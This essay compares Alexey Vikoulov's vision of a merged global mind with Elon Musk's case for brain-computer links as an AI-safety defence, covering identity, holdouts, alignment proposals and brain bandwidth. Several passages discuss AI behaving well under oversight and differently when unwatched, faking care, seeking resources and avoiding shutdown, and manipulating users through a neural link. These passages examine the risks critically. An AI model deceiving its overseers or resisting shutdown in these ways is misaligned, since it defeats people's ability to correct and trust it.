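Vikoulov's promise of lasting individuality has a similar weakness. In the interview with Gacyk, he says each of us will still feel like a separate person inside the global mind, because conscious experience is "always in the singular". He may mean that billions of people will keep having their own experiences while a larger mind forms above them. You would then survive, but the global mind wouldn't be your future self, just as a nation isn't the future self of one of its citizens. Or he may mean that the minds will fuse. The result would then experience itself as one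 individual, but it would be the only individual left. His claim that civilisation will "feel like one nerve" suggests fusion, while his talk of inviting friends into your private virtual world suggests a looser network of separate minds, and he can't have the full benefits of both.

### People who decline

Vikoulov is blunter about the species, writing in the collection that the event would mark "the end of human era" and that we will "inexorably" transcend our animal biology. He allows that some people may choose to stay biological "longer" than others, though "longer" doesn't mean permanently. In an extract from his treatise, he says we will first enhance our biological forms and then "eventually phase them out".

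A post on Ecstadelic Media Group's site comes closest to describing life for people who refuse to merge. In it, Vikoulov compares future AGIs to children who grow up and puzzle their conservative parents. He writes that some of us may "retire under their care" while the "bravest and youngest at heart" join superintelligent cyberhumanity, and he tells readers that their choice matters.

Calling those who join brave implies that refusing is timid. But if Schneider's worry is justified, a person may refuse simply because they want to stay alive.

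In these passages, Vikoulov offers such people care but mentions no rights, property or vote that would let them insist on it. In his comparison with houseplants, many owners look after their plants well, but the plants have no say in where they stand or whether they are kept. The difference in speed would make it hard for people to have a say even among well-meaning neighbours. To a mind running 1,000 times faster, a question that takes ten seconds to ask would last nearly three hours, and a 30-day public consultation would last about 82 years.

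People might not stay free to choose, either. Turner and Schneider warn that only the rich may be able to afford enhancements, or that schools, employers and governments may start to require them. They note that transhumanists have always wanted enhancement to be optional. As a modest safeguard, they propose that regulators make sellers tell customers about the dispute over personal identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. This would help people make an informed choice, but it wouldn't protect those who refused enhancements from being required to have them.

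Vikoulov's more recent writing gives AI a more central role. *Artificial and Hybrid Superintelligence as a New Kingdom of Life*, an essay he posted on 29 November 2025, opens with the claim that we are seeing "the early emergence of a new kingdom of life", based on information rather than carbon. Humans in this opening build the new form of life and witness its arrival, whereas in the 2019 collection they would transform themselves.

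This changes the emphasis more than the doctrine. The title still includes "hybrid" superintelligence, and a November 2024 press release on the Lifeboat Foundation's site still promises a "unified Global Mind". The new metaphor does leave more room for people who don't merge, since plants survived the arrival of animals. But the comparison may not hold, because animals can't live without plants and digital minds might learn to manage without people.

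## Would merging make AI safe, and how does his case differ from Musk's?

Merging probably wouldn't make AI safe, because connecting a brain to an AI doesn't by itself change the AI's goals. Vikoulov and Elon Musk have both argued that it could help. Musk proposed merging as a defence, so that people would keep some say once machines were far cleverer than they are. Vikoulov also takes the dangers seriously, but he would clearly want to merge even if AI posed none.

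### Raising an AGI as a human

Vikoulov writes in the collection that, early in the transition, we may use "Naturalization Protocol simulations" to teach AGIs human norms and values, and "ultimately interlink with them" to form the Syntellect. In his glossary, he describes the protocol as a training programme that simulates a human life. The AGI would come out of it with a value system, ethics and "generally civilized manners", and would act in the best interests of society.

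The idea has some appeal because rules written in advance never cover every case, whereas someone who has been a child, lost a friend and depended on strangers has a feel for what matters to people. But an AGI could learn what people value without coming to value the same things. Con artists, for example, understand human feelings very well. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, writes that leading models increasingly comply with safety rules under oversight and break them when unsupervised. An AGI that did the same could behave well throughout its simulated life and differently once it left the simulation.

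Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) sets out a more technical plan that partly deals with this. Developers would put AGIs in simulated worlds, measure how well they learn to care about others, and keep improving the design before releasing any. The AGIs would know nothing of the outside world, so they would have no reason to fake caring. Vikoulov's definition includes no such test, so it gives no way to tell an AGI with good values from one that only behaves well. Keeping AGIs ignorant of the outside world would be hard, though, because today's AIs learn from human writing, much of which is about computers, simulations and AI.

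Even a successful education might not be enough to make an AGI safe. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that the most we can expect of an AGI is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what we get from well-behaved people and trained animals. An AGI that made a million decisions a day, 99.99% of them acceptable, would still make 100 unacceptable ones. Society copes with people's lapses partly because no one person can overpower everybody else, but a superintelligence might be able to.

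Vikoulov could fairly answer that he only needs to make safe AI more likely. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argue that probably no method could guarantee a friendly AGI, but that developers could still make friendliness significantly more likely than not. Two of their suggestions resemble Vikoulov's plan: giving the AGI ethical instruction suited to its stage of development, and linking it tightly with the global brain.

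In his foreword, Tuynman expects AIs to be altruistic because they would lack human fear and ego, but that doesn't follow. Such an AI might be kind, or it might be as indifferent as a chess program. It could also do a lot of harm without any emotion, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off.

Tuynman's argument is also hard to reconcile with the protocol. If AIs are good because they lack our fear and ego, it seems risky to train them on simulated human lives, which are full of both, and even riskier to join them to billions of actual humans.

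### A faith for machines

In the interview that Titovskaya reprinted, Vikoulov also says that "some kind of meta-faith" could unite civilisation, or its most "enlightened" part, around the aim of building the Universal Mind. He suggests that this aim could then motivate "just-hatched" human-level AGIs and align their goals.

Habdank proposes something comparable called Simulation Theology, a worldview for AIs in which reality is a computer simulation and humanity has a function within it. The proposal borrows from forensic psychology. Habdank writes that psychopaths behave less antisocially if they have internalised a belief that they are constantly watched and can't escape the consequences of their actions. Vikoulov mentions neither a watcher nor punishment, so his faith would have to work by inspiration, and he doesn't explain how to make an AGI share it.

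Even if it did work, and an AGI devoted itself entirely to building the Universal Mind, that aim wouldn't require it to keep people alive. It might conclude it could finish sooner without them, particularly if it also accepted Vikoulov's view that machines can host the universal consciousness as well as brains can. If only the "enlightened" part of civilisation shares the faith, an AGI aligned with that part could be hostile to everyone else.

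### "SUPERALIGNMENT"

The title of Vikoulov's February 2026 book, *Superalignment*, is the term OpenAI popularised in 2023 for the problem of aligning AI much smarter than humans. Ecstadelic Media Group lists the book's three "converging strategies" as ethical-emotional, control-based and merge-based alignment, and promises a "practical engineering roadmap". Its description links merging to the "co-evolution" of humans and machines, which it says could end in the Syntellect and in cooperation instead of conflict. The description doesn't mention a device, a way to check that an AI is safe to merge with, or a reason merging would improve the AI's goals.

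The word "converging" suggests that the strategies are meant to work together, and given Vikoulov's dates, they would have to. His glossary repeats a projection that AGI will exist by 2030 and puts the Syntellect Emergence at about 2045. For some 15 years, AGIs would exist alongside people who had at most a partial link to them, and education or control would have to keep those AGIs safe. We might not get the chance to merge unless that worked, in which case we would hardly need to merge for safety.

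### Musk's argument

Musk's argument is easier to test because he put numbers in it. He expects AI to surpass us. In April 2017, he told Tim Urban, for the website Wait But Why, that people would then be like house cats unless they found a way to merge with AI. At a Neuralink presentation in July 2019, he added that even a benign AI would leave us behind.

He also argues that people with phones and computers are already partly merged with machines, and that the connection holds them back. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, he said that computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about 10. At those rates, you would need about 3,200 years to type what a computer can send in one second.

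Musk wants a brain interface to remove this obstacle. He told Urban that the limbic system, which is heavily involved in emotions and drives, already works closely with the cortex, which does most of the thinking. AI would become a third layer, as much a part of you as the other two. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system yet spends much of its time satisfying the limbic system's drives, so perhaps a superintelligent layer would serve both. In Dubai he said that this kind of symbiosis would "maybe" solve the control problem, which is how to keep AI under human control.

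He still makes the bandwidth argument. At a Neuralink presentation in June 2025, he said the average person's output over a whole day is less than one bit per second. This is consistent with the older figure, since someone who typed at 10 bits per second for 2.4 hours a day would average one bit per second.

But Musk now expects humans to have less control. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was hard to imagine humans staying in charge if they had only about 1% as much intelligence as AI. He said we can try to give AI the right values. He thinks an AI whose purpose is to understand the universe would want to keep humanity going, because people are interesting.

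This brings Musk closer to Vikoulov than he was in 2017. Both now hope that a grand purpose will keep AI friendly to humans, and Musk's purpose has the same weakness as the meta-faith. An AI that found people interesting could satisfy its curiosity by studying a few thousand of them, so curiosity alone would not give it a reason to protect everyone else.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also backs merging. He co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million of funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. The company hopes to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. In "The Merge", a 2017 blog post, Altman argued that if humans and AI both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, so it would be better for them to be one team. When OpenAI announced its investment, it gave a more ordinary commercial reason,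 that brain interfaces would be a natural way for people to use AI.

### A defence and a destination

Musk worries that we will all be like house cats to AI if we fail to merge with it. In Vikoulov's comparison, only the people who remain unenhanced are like houseplants, and he writes mostly from the perspective of those who have merged.

In his essay on the Syntellect Emergence, Vikoulov calls the change an "existential opportunity for humanity to transcend all conceivable limitations" and wants us to give up the "US vs. THEM" mindset. The existential threats he mentions there belong to a "transitional period". If somebody found a practical and reliable way to align AI, Vikoulov's case for merging would hardly change, while Musk's would shrink to the worry that people would have nothing useful to do.

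They also want different things for the individual. Musk's merged human is still one person, with a brain, a will and an AI layer, and Musk stressed in 2019 that merging would be optional. Vikoulov expects people to leave their brains behind and join a global mind, which raises doubts about whether they would survive the change.

So Vikoulov and Musk would disagree about which futures count as a success. If people in 2060 still had biological brains and governed AI well through ordinary laws and institutions, that would be a good result by the standard Musk set in 2017, but Vikoulov would think humanity had stopped short. If instead a single mind ran the planet and contained faint traces of everyone who had joined it, Vikoulov would welcome it as the next stage of evolution. By Musk's old standard it would be a failure, because human will would no longer be in charge of anything.

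Musk has more reason to hurry, since an interface that arrives after superintelligence comes too late to keep it in check. Vikoulov told Gacyk that we are "destined" to become one mind, and in January 2026 he wrote that intelligence "doesn't merely grow, it integrates". His publisher sounds more anxious in its description of "SUPERALIGNMENT", which places humanity "at a crossroads" between existential risk and opportunity. That is hard to reconcile with Vikoulov's claim about destiny, because a crossroads implies that the outcome is still open.

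### Is the brain too slow?

Musk assumes we communicate slowly because our fingers and voices are slow. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in "The unbearable slowness of being" (*Neuron*, 2025) that the brain itself is the bottleneck. They also put the rate at about 10 bits per second. For example, a typist typing 120 words a minute hits about 10 keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit.

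Zheng and Meister also found similar rates in tasks where finger speed isn't the limit. In one kind of Rubik's Cube contest, competitors study the cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so it takes about 65 bits to identify one. A champion who studied it for 5.5 seconds was taking in about 12 bits per second. Our senses gather about a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of them. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he could use a telephone instead.

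If they are right, a faster connection would give people no more influence over AI than a keyboard does. The best reply is that their figure covers only deliberate thought and action, while the brain does much more without our noticing. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski made this point in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Their main example was the constant unconscious control of the body. An implant might tap some of that activity, but Musk's argument requires it to convey your opinion of an AI's plans, which the signals that keep you upright don't contain.

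Vikoulov can avoid this objection more easily because he wants to replace the slow brain altogether, but that raises the problem of whether the person would survive the replacement.

### Superintelligence may come first

In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities might be able to use Neuralink's technology in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027). At the end of 2026, Neuralink's recipients are still trial volunteers with serious medical conditions. At Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. If he is right about AI, implants have about four years to progress from moving a cursor to sharing thoughts, and to reach enough people to matter.

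One reply is to slow AI down until the interfaces are ready. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the laboratories did not pause. Six months would have made little difference anyway, because safe implants for the general public probably need decades. If governments could hold AI back for that long, researchers could spend the time on alignment itself.

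A more promising reply is that AI could design better interfaces for us, and it may well do so. But we would then depend on a very capable AI to design the device that was supposed to protect us from such AIs. We would already need good reason to trust that AI before putting its device in our heads.

### The AI at the other end

Giving instructions takes little bandwidth. You can pick one address out of a billion with 30 bits, so at 10 bits per second you could tell a taxi driver where to go in three seconds. Stating the address faster wouldn't help if the driver intended to go somewhere else, and a faster connection to a misaligned AI wouldn't help for the same reason.

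A link could even make AI more dangerous, because an interface that writes to the brain would give the AI a direct way to change what its user wants. The user might then sincerely approve of whatever it did. Musk's comparison with the cortex doesn't remove this worry. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together and die together, so neither gains by harming the other, whereas an AI in a data centre would outlive its user.

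A link could help with alignment by giving developers better information. People can't put everything they care about into words, so an AI that could detect their unease directly might catch mistakes they would never have mentioned. That would be useful if the AI's goal were already to get things right, but an AI with a different goal could use the same signals to learn how to keep people calm. Brain activity also shows what a person feels now, which can differ a lot from what they would endorse after thinking it over.

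### Whose will?

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it confers, including lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, and that an AI doesn't have to go rogue for this to be a threat. Even if the link worked perfectly and the AI did what its user wanted, merging would give that power to people, and some of them would misuse it. If two billion people had merged and one in a billion of them tried to cause a catastrophe each year, there would be two attempts a year on average.

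Musk's answer has been to spread AI widely, so that no single person or company can dominate and the well-meaning majority can restrain the rest. This is a reasonable way to prevent a dictatorship, but it works less well against threats such as an engineered virus, which one person could release before others could respond.

Vikoulov's answer is more radical. He wants people to merge into a single global mind, which would have no rivals to attack. But billions of people would first go through years of partial merging, when many would have new powers but none would have fused into that mind. Once it formed, there would also be no one outside it to notice or correct its mistakes.
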